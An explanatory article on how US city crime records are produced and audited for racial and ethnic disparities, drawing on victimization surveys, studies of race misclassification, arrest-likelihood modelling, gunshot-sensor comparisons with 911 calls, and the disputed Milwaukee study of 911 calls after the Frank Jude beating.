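# Racial and Ethnic Disparities in US City Crime Data and the Audits That Measure Them

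## How a crime becomes a number in a city's data

City crime data are a police department's records of the offenses it has learned about. In American cities, these records show different amounts of crime for Black, Hispanic, Asian and White residents, and for the neighborhoods where they live. Part of the gap reflects real differences in crime. Part may come from how offenses are recorded, because an offense enters the data only if someone tells the police or an officer comes across it, and an officer then writes it down. Researchers have tried to separate the two by auditing police data, which means comparing the records with some other measure of the same crimes.

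The FBI has gathered crime counts from local agencies since 1930, and more than 19,000 agencies may now send theirs. Legislators, city planners, reporters and social scientists treat the counts as a measure of how safe a place is, and police departments use them to decide where to send officers.

### A burglary

Suppose someone forces the back door of a rented house and takes a laptop. Only the burglar knows about the crime until the tenants notice it. They will notice quickly if the door is hanging off its hinges, but they might never notice if the burglar instead came through an unlocked window and took forty dollars from a drawer.

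Someone then has to call the police, and often nobody does. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report on the national victimization survey, found that 41% of burglaries and trespasses were reported to the police. A July 2026 bulletin from the Presley Center, a criminology research center at the University of California, Riverside, gives several reasons. Some victims fear retaliation, think the matter too small, or expect that officers will not believe them, and people who distrust the police are generally less likely to call. There is no reason to expect these motives to be equally common in every group or neighborhood, and most of the audits are about this reporting step.

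According to the FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025), the data usually come from the incident report that an officer takes when the complainant first contacts the police. If no officer responds to a reported burglary, or the officer talks to the tenants but files no report, the burglary appears at most in the call log. How much officers record also changes over time. In *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, Lauritsen and Lopez (2025) cite an analysis that attributed part of the rise in police-recorded violent crime from 1973 to 1992 to more productive police work, and they warn that reduced staffing could lower the counts.

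Finally, the department classifies the incident, which the FBI asks it to do after a preliminary investigation. An officer who finds an unlocked door and nothing missing may write "trespass". The FBI collects only arrests for trespass, so unless the police arrest someone, the intrusion won't appear in the national file, though it may stay in the city's own. Investigators can also mark a report "unfounded" if they conclude that no crime took place. If a burglar breaks into 11 compartments of a self-storage building, the department reports one burglary and notes that it involved 11 premises.

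Sergio Diaz, a former police chief of Riverside, told the Presley Center that property crime leaves a lot of room for interpretation at this stage. He recalled a Los Angeles police official who mused about counting unreturned rental cars as embezzlements, which would have lowered the closely watched count of motor vehicle thefts even if no cars were returned. Diaz did not know whether the department went ahead.

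### A drug sale

When one man sells another a small bag of heroin, both get what they want, so neither is likely to call the police. The FBI classifies burglary as a crime against property and drug offenses as crimes against society. For a crime against society, the victim field contains only a code for the public at large.

Unless a neighbor complains, a drug sale enters the data only if an officer sees it or finds the drugs in a search. Noticing and reporting the crime then become one event, and its likelihood depends on where officers are and what they are looking for. Crimes found this way are called police-discovered, while those that police learn of from a victim or witness, such as the burglary, are called victim-reported. Even after finding the drugs, the officer may confiscate them without filing a report, or may record the offense as possession instead of selling.

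Counts of police-discovered crime can therefore change greatly with policy. Drug arrests rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to more than 1.58 million in 2000 as the War on Drugs expanded, according to the Presley Center. The counts also depend on where people buy drugs. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) analyzed marijuana users' answers to a federal health survey. Among men aged 18 to 25 living below the poverty line, 39% of Black users had bought marijuana in a public place, compared with 15% of White users. White users mostly bought it in someone's home, where a passing patrol can't see the sale.

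Drug offenses are also hard to count, as Butcher and colleagues point out. One can count burglaries, at least in principle, but it is much less clear how many offenses a person commits by keeping a bag of drugs in a drawer for a month and smoking from it every evening.

### The reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of crimes that occurred which reached the police. Some studies use a stricter version and count a crime as reported only if the police also recorded it. The audits rest on a simple identity:

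**recorded crimes = true crimes × reporting rate**

The stricter version of the identity is exact if the file has no mistaken or misclassified entries. The plain version also assumes that officers write up everything they hear about. Losses at each step multiply. If residents notice 95% of burglaries and report about 60% of those, officers write up 90% of the reports, and 95% of the write-ups are classified as burglary, then about half of all burglaries are missing from the data (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.49).

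Suppose two census tracts, small statistical areas of a few thousand residents that researchers often use to represent neighborhoods, each have 100 burglaries in a year. Residents report 60% of the burglaries in Tract A and 40% in Tract B. The city's file shows 60 burglaries in Tract A and 40 in Tract B, so Tract A appears to have 50% more burglaries only because its residents reported a larger share. Researchers call this difference in reporting rates between groups or places differential reporting.

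An analyst at city hall sees only the 60 and the 40, and quite different pairs of neighborhoods would produce the same two numbers.

| | Tract A | Tract B | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal crime, unequal reporting | 100 burglaries, 60% reported | 100 burglaries, 40% reported | 60 and 40 |
| Unequal crime, equal reporting | 120 burglaries, 50% reported | 80 burglaries, 50% reported | 60 and 40 |
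| More crime in Tract B, hidden by reporting | 75 burglaries, 80% reported | 160 burglaries, 25% reported | 60 and 40 |

More data of the same kind will not help. Ten years of records would show 600 and 400, which fit the same three stories. The analyst has two known numbers and four unknown ones. Dividing one tract's identity by the other's makes the problem a little smaller: the ratio of recorded crimes equals the ratio of true crimes times the ratio of reporting rates. So it is enough to learn that people in Tract A report one and a half times as often as people in Tract B, even without knowing either rate. But nobody can learn that from the police file, and an audit therefore needs a benchmark, an independent measure of crime with which to compare the police data. Several kinds are in use:

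- A victimization survey asks a sample of people what crimes they suffered and whether they told the police.
- A self-report survey asks people about their own offenses, such as the number of days on which they used marijuana.
- A sensor, such as a network of microphones that picks up gunfire, logs events whether or not anyone calls.
- Another institution's records, such as death certificates, count some of the same events by a separate route.
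- Emergency calls catch a crime one step before the incident report, so they can expose losses in recording but not crimes that nobody phoned in.
- A crime that rarely goes unrecorded, such as homicide, can serve as a rough guide to how much other violence a place has.
- A statistical model can estimate reporting rates from neighborhood characteristics where no direct measure exists.

No source counts every crime. The national victimization survey interviews households, so it leaves out businesses, children under 12, homeless people and people in institutions, as Lauritsen and Lopez explain. A shop break-in can therefore appear in police data but not in the survey. The survey's results also depend on its questionnaire. The crime analyst Asher (2026) reports in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran its old survey alongside a redesigned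 one in 2024, and the redesigned one picked up far more crime. The difference was generally larger for crimes that victims are less likely to report.

### Whose race?

If an unseen burglar breaks into a Black family's home in a tract where most residents are Hispanic, a table of "burglaries by race" could count the crime under Black, Hispanic or unknown, depending on whether the table classifies burglaries by victim, neighborhood or offender. Arguments about crime data often switch between these meanings.

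The victim's race bears most directly on reporting, since the victim usually decides whether to call the police. The offender's race is often missing for property crime. In an FBI example, a witness sees two burglars in ski masks running away, and the police agency has to record both as race unknown. Drug cases have no individual victim, so any racial comparison of drug records concerns the people officers caught. The race of a neighborhood's residents comes from the census, not the police. Researchers match the address of each crime to a census tract and look up who lives there, often because the city has published an address and nothing about the people involved.

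The victim's race, the offender's race and the neighborhood's racial makeup often match. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) notes that most violent victimization happens within one racial group, though American Indian people are more often victimized by someone of another race. But a neighborhood's overall reporting rate does not show how often each group reports crime. In a tract with 50 Black and 50 White burglary victims and a reporting rate of 50%, both groups may report half of their burglaries, or either group may report 70% and the other 30%.

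Federal forms long treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, separate from race. The FBI's list of offender races therefore consists of White, Black, American Indian, Asian, Pacific Islander and unknown, while "Hispanic" is recorded in a separate field that agencies may leave blank. An officer with only the race field to fill in usually records a Hispanic suspect as White. Criminal Legal News reported that Louisiana traffic records listed many Hispanic drivers as White, and that a state police spokesperson defended the practice by citing national standards that do not include Hispanic as a race.

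*Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) provides the best measure of these errors. The study linked court and prison records from 2000 to 2019 to census and other federal records, in which people mostly describe themselves or their relatives. Courts had listed 15 to 16% of Hispanic defendants as Hispanic, most often mislabeling the others as White. Prisons, which have practical reasons to get this right, correctly listed 67% of Hispanic prisoners. About a quarter of Asian and Pacific Islander people were labeled correctly in either system, compared with well over 90% of White and Black people. Courts typically copy race from the police incident report, so much of the error probably starts with the officer. The study covers defendants and prisoners, so it doesn't measure how often police mislabel victims, who can tell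 the officer their race and ethnicity.

In a made-up city of 10,000 White, 5,000 Hispanic and 5,000 Black residents, police arrest 100 White, 100 Hispanic and 135 Black people in one year. The true arrest rates are 10, 20 and 27 per 1,000. If officers record 80 of the 100 Hispanic arrestees as White, dividing the recorded arrests by the census population gives a White rate of 18 and a Hispanic rate of 4. Hispanic residents, whose true rate is twice the White rate, now appear to have less than a quarter of it. The Black rate is still 27, but it falls from 2.7 times the White rate to 1.5 times. The error therefore also distorts comparisons between Black and White people, even when nearly all of them are labeled correctly. Counting arrests by neighborhood avoids relying on the officer's label, but it describes places instead of people.

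### Disparity and data bias

A disparity is a gap in recorded crime between groups or neighborhoods, whatever its cause. Data bias is the narrower claim that the records capture a larger share of the crimes in one group or place than in another. All three rows in the table of Tracts A and B have the same disparity, but only two have data bias. A benchmark is needed to determine which row applies.

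Some gaps in crime are real. In surveys from 2012 to 2019, which do not depend on police files, households headed by a Black person experienced 29.4 burglaries per 1,000 and households headed by a White person 21.2, according to the National Academies. Police data would therefore show a higher burglary rate for Black households even if every burglary were recorded. The National Academies tie gaps like this one largely to poverty and neighborhood conditions, so a disparity can be an injustice even when the data are unbiased. Biased data can also hide a real gap. If Tract B had 150 burglaries with 40% reported, and Tract A had 100 with 60% reported, police files would show 60 in each.

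The choice of benchmark can change the result considerably. Butcher and colleagues divided recorded marijuana incidents by an estimate of true offenses, separately for Black and White people, in 2,083 counties. With days of use as the benchmark, police recorded offenses by Black people at more than twice the White rate in 1,494 counties. With days on which people bought marijuana in public as the benchmark, the number fell to 574. I would not call either figure the correct one, because the benchmarks suit different questions. Days of use are suited to checking whether police files reflect who uses marijuana, while public purchases come closer to testing whether officers record the same visible conduct equally. Neither benchmark explains why the remaining gap exists.

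### Software that learns from the records

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will be recorded next, so that a department can send patrols there. Unlike tools that score individual people, it scores places. One forerunner is CompStat, the New York City Police Department's practice, begun in the 1990s, of mapping recent crimes to find hot spots, small areas with unusually much crime. The software typically takes the type, place and time of past incidents, divides the city into small cells, scores each cell for the coming day or shift, and lists the highest-scoring cells for officers to patrol. PredPol is the best-known commercial product. Because the software learns only from recorded crimes, even a perfect forecast would be 60 burglaries in Tract A and 40 in Tract B. A department that assigned patrols in proportion would give Tract A 50% more than Tract B, even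 though both had the same number of break-ins. Drug offenses add the risk of a feedback loop, in which patrols find crimes, those crimes enter the data, and the department sends more patrols to the same place.

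## Who reports crimes to the police, according to the national victimization survey

The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) is the main source of data on how often Americans report crimes to the police. The Census Bureau runs it for the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Its sample is large enough to compare racial groups nationally, though with wide margins of error, but far too small to describe a single neighborhood.

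### The interview

In a typical year the survey reaches about 240,000 people aged 12 or older in about 150,000 households. The Census Bureau first selects a set of large metropolitan areas, counties and groups of counties, and then selects addresses inside them (Tapp and Coen 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). A household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and the bureau interviews each eligible member every six months, seven times in all. The first interview is usually in person, and the rest are in person or by phone. The sample includes people in dormitories and rooming houses, but not people on military bases.

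Interviewers begin with short questions to help respondents remember incidents, such as whether anyone has attacked or threatened them with a weapon, with a thrown rock or bottle, or by punching or choking. If a respondent says yes, the interviewer fills out a longer form on each incident, covering the offender's apparent race, the weapon, any injuries, and the place and time. Usually one adult answers for the whole household about burglaries and thefts. The questions cover the previous six months, so the 2024 results include crimes from July 2023 to November 2024.

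The long form also asks whether the police learned of the incident. An incident counts as "reported" if the victim, a relative, a witness or a school official called the police, or if officers were already at the scene. The reporting rate is based on these answers. Victims usually don't know whether an officer wrote up the incident, and some may not know that a bystander called.

Each interview then gets a weight, the number of people the respondent represents. In 2024, 109,341 respondents represented 286 million people, or about 2,600 each. The weights match the sample to known population totals and are meant to compensate for people who did not take part. A reporting rate is a ratio of weighted counts. If a robbery victim with a weight of 3,000 told the police and another with a weight of 2,000 did not, the estimated rate is 60%.

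Only about 1.45% of people suffered a violent crime in 2024, so even this sample contains few victims. The resulting uncertainty is usually measured by the standard error. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the survey. The 2024 intervals are wider than usual because the Bureau of Justice Statistics tested its redesigned questionnaire on half of the households, and Tapp and Coen's results come from the half that answered the old one.

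### Reporting rates by crime and by race

The newest published reporting rates come from that report, which appeared in September 2025. The intervals in the table follow from its standard errors.

| Crime | Reported, 2023 | Reported, 2024 | 95% interval, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 68–82% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 63–84% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 58–80% |
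| Burglary and trespassing | 43% | 41% | 35–47% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 33–48% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% | 23–28% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 10–37% |
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% | 43–53% |
| All property crime | 30% | 30% | 28–33% |

Police data therefore miss some crimes much more than others. Police may learn of three-quarters of a city's car thefts but only a quarter of its ordinary thefts, even before any losses in recording. Some reporting rates are also unstable. The rate for robbery rose by 31 percentage points in a single year, and the rate for rape and sexual assault fell by 22. Both changes are statistically significant, but robbery victims are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a year. Averaging several years of these rates would be a better way to correct police counts.

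For race, the report gives reporting rates only for violent crime:

| Victim | Reported, 2023 | Reported, 2024 | 95% interval, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42% | 48% | 41–55% |
| Black | 56% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Hispanic | 48% | 48% | 34–62% |
| Asian, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 29% | 40% | 18–62% |

Black victims reported crimes to the police at the highest rate in both 2023 and 2024. In 2023 their rate was 14 points higher than White victims', slightly more than the margin of error of about 12 points on the difference. In 2024 the difference was 3 points, with a margin of about 16, so Black victims' true rate could have been well above or well below White victims'. Hispanic victims reported at about the same rate as White victims in 2024 and somewhat more often in 2023, but the 2023 difference was well within the margin of error.

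A modest difference in reporting can greatly change how a disparity looks in police data. In 2023, Black people experienced 26.9 violent victimizations per 1,000 and White people 22.5, a difference of 20%. The rates for victimizations reported to the police were 15.0 and 9.4, a difference of 60%. This follows from the identity in the previous section, since a crime ratio of 1.20 times a reporting ratio of 1.33 gives about 1.60. In 2024, when the reporting rates were closer, the difference was 6% for all victimizations and 12% for those reported to the police.

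The seriousness of the crimes alone does not seem to explain why Black victims' reporting rate was 14 points higher than White victims'. In 2023, victims reported 51% of serious violence (rape and sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) and 41% of simple assaults. Serious violence made up 46% of the victimizations of Black people and 37% of those of White people. If both groups had reported each kind at the national rate, this difference would have produced a gap of less than one point. The comparison is crude, since it uses only two categories and ignores injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender.

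### Assaults between Black people

A study of 5,191 assaults in 40 large metropolitan areas, based on NCVS interviews from 1996 to 2004, found that victims or members of their households reported 44% of the assaults in which both victim and offender were Black. The rate was between 25% and 33% for the other combinations of Black and White victims and offenders. These results contradict the common assumption that Black communities report crime least because police have treated Black Americans worse and Black victims therefore trust the police less.

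These rates exclude assaults that the police learned of in other ways, such as a stranger's call, so they are not directly comparable with the national figures above. The researchers also found no significant relation between third-party calls and the victim's race. The rate for assaults by White offenders on Black victims is the least certain because the sample had only 173 of them.

Violence by Black offenders against Black victims, the pairing with the highest rate of reporting to police, is also the most common kind for Black victims. In the 2024 survey, it made up about 63% of the violent incidents against Black people in which the victim could identify the offender's race.

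In the survey, Black victims report crimes to the police most often, followed by Hispanic and then White victims. *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd* describes this ranking as a well-documented pattern. The ranking does not show that distrust has no effect. The paper offers the explanation that people can distrust the police and still call them because they have nobody else to turn to. Black victims might call even more often if they trusted the police more. The survey measures how often people call, which is what matters for the completeness of police data, but not how willingly they call.

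The 40-area study tested sociologist Donald Black's theory that the use of the law depends on the social rank of the people involved. As the theory predicted, race was more strongly related to reporting in metropolitan areas where Black and White residents were more segregated and further apart economically. But the theory could not explain the high rate of reporting when the victim and offender were both Black.

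If there were 100 assaults between Black people and 100 between White people, households would report 44 of the first group to the police and at most 33 of the second. The police would hear of at least a third more Black offenders than White offenders, even though the true numbers were equal. This runs against the usual worry that crime in Black neighborhoods goes unseen.

### Reporting in 52 metropolitan areas

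Earlier research had found a national decline in how often victims reported crimes to the police, but had not examined whether it differed by race or by the kind of place where victims lived. *Declines in victims calling the police in 21st-century America* (Xie, Ortiz Solis and Chauhan, 2024) examines both, using NCVS data from 52 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2015. It compares reporting by Black, Latino and Asian victims with reporting by White victims, and tests whether the differences varied with the Black and immigrant shares of an area's population.

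Averaged over all areas, Black, Latino and Asian victims were often about as likely as White victims to notify the police. But in areas with larger Black or immigrant populations, minority victims were less likely than White victims to report. Reporting of property crime also fell more steeply where the immigrant share was higher.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. In one metropolitan area, 45% of minority victims and 40% of White victims report to the police. In another, which has many more immigrants, the rates are 35% and 40%. Both groups average 40%, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would find no difference. Xie and colleagues suggest that this kind of variation between places helps explain why earlier studies of race and reporting disagreed.

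This finding makes it harder to correct a city's crime data with national rates. Those rates might mislead in cities with large Black or immigrant populations, whose data attract most of the suspicion. An analyst using the 2023 figures would conclude that Black victims in such a city report crimes more often than White victims, when they may report them less often.

This finding also seems to conflict with the 40-area study, in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate. The conflict is smaller than it looks because the older study covers only assaults, ends in 2004 and separates incidents by the offender's race as well as the victim's, while the newer one also covers property crime and adds Latino and Asian victims. The same victim can be more willing to report an assault than a stolen bicycle. The data from the 52 areas also don't explain why minority victims report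 less in some of them. Areas with many immigrants differ from others in their police departments, housing and mix of crimes, so fear of deportation is only one possible explanation. The studies of immigration enforcement test it more directly.

### Correcting police records for unreported crime

Researchers can also use the survey's reporting rates to estimate how many crimes are missing from police records. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to examine how often violent crimes by Black and White offenders lead to an arrest. Police records alone overstate that likelihood because unreported crimes almost never lead to an arrest.

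Blumstein and Cohen tried something similar in 1979 with data from Washington, D.C. They in effect multiplied the arrest rate for recorded crimes by a fixed reporting rate for each type of crime and race of offender. This works badly because the crimes in the survey differ from those in the police data. In the police data that Fogliato and colleagues used, the victim knew the offender in 85% of aggravated assaults, compared with about 60% in the survey. Victims treat an attack by a relative differently from an attack by a stranger, so one reporting rate cannot fit both sources.

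The newer method therefore estimates a separate probability of reporting for each incident. It uses 11,145 violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that NCVS respondents described between 2003 and 2020. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts whether the police found out about an incident from the age, sex and race of both people, their relationship, injuries, weapons, the time, the type of place, the region, the year and the type of crime. The resulting formula gives the probability of reporting, π(*z*), for a crime with traits *z*.

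The next step applies the formula to about 3.3 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2006 to 2015. An incident with a reporting probability of one-half stands for two crimes, itself and one that nobody reported. In general:

**estimated crimes = the sum, over all recorded crimes, of 1 / π(*z*)**

The reporting rate is the number of recorded crimes divided by this total, and the arrest rate for all crimes is the number of arrests divided by the same total. Suppose a police file contains two assaults, one with a reporting probability of 25% and one with 50%, and police made an arrest only in the second. The first represents four assaults and the second represents two, for a total of six. The reporting rate is two in six, or 33%. Police made an arrest in 50% of the recorded assaults but only 17% of all assaults.

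The last step tests whether offenders of different races face different chances of arrest for similar crimes. A second logistic regression estimates *q*, the chance that a crime with given traits leads to an arrest, whether or not anyone reported it. Because the file contains only recorded crimes, the chance of arrest within it is higher. It equals *q*/π, where π is the chance that the crime is reported. For example, crimes with a 20% chance of arrest and a 50% chance of being reported will have a 40% chance of arrest in the file. The regression chooses *q* so that *q*/π best fits the arrests police made.

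The table shows the results before this last step, for crimes with one offender.

| Offense | Reporting rate: Black / White offenders | Arrests, % of recorded crimes: Black / White | Arrests, % of all crimes: Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 55 / 51 | 17 / 33 | 9 / 17 |
| Aggravated assault | 63 / 60 | 40 / 56 | 25 / 34 |
| Simple assault | 47 / 45 | 38 / 50 | 18 / 22 |
| Sex offenses | 21 / 19 | 22 / 24 | 5 / 5 |
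| All four | 48 / 44 | 37 / 49 | 17 / 21 |

Victims reported crimes by Black offenders slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it was even weaker after the model accounted for other traits of the crime. Black offenders made up an estimated 39% of offenders in all violent crimes and 41% of those in the police file, and white offenders made up the rest. Uneven reporting thus inflated the Black share by about two percentage points, which is small next to the disparities that people argue about. This suggests that victims' choices about calling the police explain little of the racial makeup of violent crime records in these states.

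The arrest rates changed much more. Before the adjustment, 49% of crimes by White offenders and 37% of crimes by Black offenders led to an arrest. Afterward the rates were 21% and 17%, so the gap narrowed from 12 points to 4. Most of the narrowing occurred because both rates fell by more than half. The ratio of the White rate to the Black rate fell only from 1.3 to about 1.2.

Comparing similar crimes removed most of the remaining gap in arrests between White and Black offenders. The odds of arrest were almost the same for sexual offenses and both kinds of assault, but for robbery they were 23% higher for White offenders. Without this adjustment, the gaps for robbery and assault were larger. Further checks suggested that White people who assaulted Black victims were more likely to be arrested than Black people who did, but that the offender's race made almost no difference when the victim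 was White.

A lower arrest rate for Black offenders could reflect lenient policing, or it could mean that police solve fewer of the crimes against Black victims, who are the usual victims of Black offenders. The calculation provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

The most important of the method's several assumptions is that two crimes with the same listed traits are equally likely to be reported wherever they happen. If people in one city call the police less than people elsewhere, the method will miss it, because the public survey files contain little about location. Researchers with access to restricted files have found large differences between neighborhoods, as Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge. The 52-area results also cast doubt on the assumption, because the racial gap varied from place to place. The 16 states include Michigan, Virginia and Tennessee but not California,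 Texas, Florida or New York.

The method also assumes that officers write up every crime they hear about. If they do not, the formula underestimates the number of crimes, and the true arrest rates are even lower. The model is only moderately good at telling reported crimes from unreported ones. Given one of each, it would identify the reported one somewhat more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more flexible model gave nearly the same results for robbery and assault but quite different reporting rates for sex offenses, for which the standard errors were already close to 20 percentage points.

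The study covers only Black and White people and leaves out Asian offenders and victims. Police had listed about 90% of the offenders known to be Hispanic as White, so the "White" figures include most Hispanic offenders, whose victims may report crimes at a different rate.

### People and crimes the survey misses

The survey provides the least information about Asian victims. They reported violent crime at a lower rate than White victims in both 2023 and 2024. The gap averaged about 10 percentage points over the two years, with a margin of error of about 14. If the 2024 sample matched the population, it would have contained at most about 70 Asian or Pacific Islander victims of violence. The published figure also combines people of Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese, Samoan and many other origins, who may well differ more from each other than from White victims. The 40-area study left out Asian victims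 because there were too few, and Xie and colleagues could include them only by pooling 16 years of interviews. The evidence fits the common view that Asian Americans underreport crime, but it is too weak to establish it.

In 2024, 60% of eligible households took part in the survey, and 81% of eligible people in those households gave interviews, so about half of the people sought were interviewed. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports rates of 53% and 78%, which means about four in ten were interviewed. The 2025 survey also has no interviews for October and November, when federal funding had lapsed. The Census Bureau compensated by giving more weight to interviews from July, August, September and December.

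Weights can correct for having too few young people or Black households in the sample, because their true numbers are known from other sources, but not for having too few people who avoid officials. If half of a group answers the survey and reports 50% of crimes to the police, while the half that refuses reports 30%, the true rate is 40% but the survey shows 50%.

Someone who speaks little English may find it hard to describe a robbery to either a police dispatcher or a survey interviewer, so the same crime can be missing from both police records and the survey. The survey's annual report doesn't give rates of reporting to police by language or citizenship, but it puts the 2024 rate of violent victimization at 13.4 per 1,000 for noncitizens and 24.0 for citizens. Noncitizens may have been safer, or they may have told interviewers less.

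The redesigned questionnaire records more crime than the old one, which gives an idea of how much respondents leave out, especially, as Asher noted, about crimes that victims often don't report to the police. In 2024 the old questionnaire recorded 2.0 rapes and sexual assaults per 1,000 people, and the new one recorded 3.2. The rates for simple assault were 14.4 and 18.8, and the robbery rate was 2.2 on both. Motor vehicle theft does not fit the pattern, since victims report most car thefts to the police, yet the new questionnaire recorded about 40% more of them. Changing the wording and order of questions should not change how much crime there is, so either the old questionnaire missed many incidents or the new one counts some that it shouldn't.

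Missing incidents matter most for racial comparisons if victims in some groups leave out more than victims in others. Suppose two groups each suffer 100 assaults and report 40 to the police. Victims in both groups tell the interviewer about all 40 reported assaults, but the first group mentions 54 of the other 60 and the second only 36. The survey's reporting rate is then 43% for the first group (40 of 94) and 53% for the second (40 of 76), although the true rate is 40% for both. The higher rates among Black victims could partly result from such differences in what victims tell interviewers, and more interviews with the same questionnaire would not show whether they do.

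The last obstacle is that the survey doesn't provide estimates for areas smaller than a metropolitan area. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has published national figures and estimates for the biggest states, which it announced in *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025), and researchers have used files that identify metropolitan areas. The 2024 results come from 69,396 households, fewer than one for each of the country's more than 80,000 census tracts. About 1% of households had a burglary or trespass that year, so even a tract with 100 households in the sample would yield about one case. Some researchers therefore predict a tract's reporting rate from its characteristics, and others look for an independent count of crimes on the same streets.

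## Gunshot sensors compared with residents' 911 calls

Police in many American cities use networks of rooftop microphones to detect gunfire. The best-known network is ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells. As Carr and Doleac (2016) explain in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, the system locates a shot using recordings from several microphones. Software classifies the noise as gunfire or something else, such as a firework. If it seems to be gunfire, the police get an alert with the time and place, whether or not anyone calls 911.

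### Calls per alert

Researchers can estimate how often residents report gunfire by dividing the number of 911 calls about shots by the number of gunshot sensor alerts. In a made-up neighborhood, people fire guns on 100 occasions in a year, and residents report 20 of them to 911. The sensors detect 80 of the 100 and mistake 20 fireworks for gunshots, for a total of 100 alerts. Dividing 20 calls by 100 alerts gives 20%, which is the true reporting rate because, in this case, the 20 missed shootings and 20 false alerts cancel out. The table adds two versions of the following year.

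| | Shootings | Alerts | Calls | Calls per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 gunshots + 20 fireworks | 20 | 20% |
| Second year, fewer residents call | 100 | 80 gunshots + 20 fireworks | 10 | 10% |
| Second year, more fireworks | 100 | 80 gunshots + 120 fireworks | 20 | 10% |

The ratio halves in both versions of the second year, although residents changed their behavior in only one. If nobody calls about fireworks and each reported shooting brings one call, then:

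**calls ÷ alerts = reporting rate × (actual shootings ÷ alerts)**

A change in the ratio therefore reflects a change in reporting only if the sensors' accuracy, meaning the number of alerts per actual shooting, stays constant, even if that accuracy is poor. If the sensors caught only 50 of the 100 shootings and made no other mistakes, the first year's rate would be 40%, twice the true rate, but it would still halve if residents made half as many calls. Comparing two neighborhoods requires the same accuracy in both.

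### Washington and Durham

Carr and Doleac made an early estimate of how often residents of Washington, D.C., reported gunfire, using sensor alerts and 911 calls from January 2011 to June 2013 in the four police districts with sensors. They ran a regression that compared hours in the same district at the same time of day and year. Counting the calls near the time of each alert would have overstated reporting, because gunfire and unrelated calls are both common late at night. Each additional shooting brought 0.124 more calls about gunfire, which implies a reporting rate of about 12%. The estimates ranged from 9% in the Third District to 18% in the Fifth, so people in one part of the city may have reported gunfire twice as often as people in another. Only 2.3% of shootings led to a police record of an assault with a dangerous weapon.

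The true reporting rate was probably higher than 12%. Employees of seven police departments estimated that between 50% and 97% of alerts were real gunfire, with an average estimate of 67%. If a third of Washington's alerts were false and nobody called about those, residents reported about 19% of real shootings. The hourly counts also fail to match a shot at 10:59 with a call about it at 11:01.

A more recent test in Durham, North Carolina, found very different rates depending on what counts as a shooting. Durham's police used ShotSpotter in part of the city for a year starting in December 2022, and Duke Law's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024) matched the alerts with 911 calls and with what officers found. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

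| What counts as a shooting | Number | Share with a 911 call |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor alert | 1,039 | 21% |
| Alerts that police confirmed as shootings | 169 | 57% |
| Shootings that wounded or killed someone | 52 | 96% |

Police confirmed 45% of the alerts that came with a 911 call and 9% of those that did not. Some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably fireworks. In other cases, officers may have found nothing because they had no witness to tell them where to look. The true reporting rate for gunfire in the area is therefore likely between 21% and 57%.

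Durham's sensors also missed 113 of the 282 shootings that police confirmed in the area, or 40%. ShotSpotter did better in a 1997 trial in Redwood City, California, where it detected nearly 80% of test shots.

Residents might also stop calling 911 about gunshots once they know sensors are in place, and the sensors would then change the behavior they are supposed to help measure. Such calls fell by 12% in the area with sensors and by 2% in the rest of Durham. Duke Law found no clear sign that the sensors were the reason, since the amount of gunfire may have changed too.

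### Milwaukee after the beating of Frank Jude

Before researchers had sensor data for many cities, they tried to detect changes in reporting from 911 calls alone. The best-known attempt concerns the beating of Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, by white Milwaukee police officers outside a house party in October 2004. Residents learned of the beating on February 6, 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* printed a photograph of his swollen face on its front page.

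*Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) compares weekly crime-related 911 calls in 596 small Milwaukee neighborhoods before and after a newspaper story about police officers beating Frank Jude, a Black man. The data run from March 2004 to December 2005. The study fits a straight line to the weeks before the story, extends it to estimate how many calls residents would have made without the story, and fits a curve to the weeks after. It controls for the season, the number of recorded crimes and the fixed traits of each neighborhood. After the story appeared, calls gradually fell below the expected number and stayed there for more than a year. The total shortfall was about 22,200 calls, compared with about 110,000 that residents actually made. Neighborhoods where at least two-thirds of residents were Black accounted for 56%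 of the shortfall. Calls about car accidents rose over the same weeks, so a general problem with the 911 system is an unlikely explanation.

Four years later, Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, traced the result to an extreme outlier in the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story. A fitted curve bends toward an extreme point at its end, which changes the estimates for earlier weeks. Without that week, the same model showed no statistically significant decline. Analyses limited to the weeks close to the story also showed no such decline in Black neighborhoods, in White neighborhoods or citywide, and the raw number of calls was stable.

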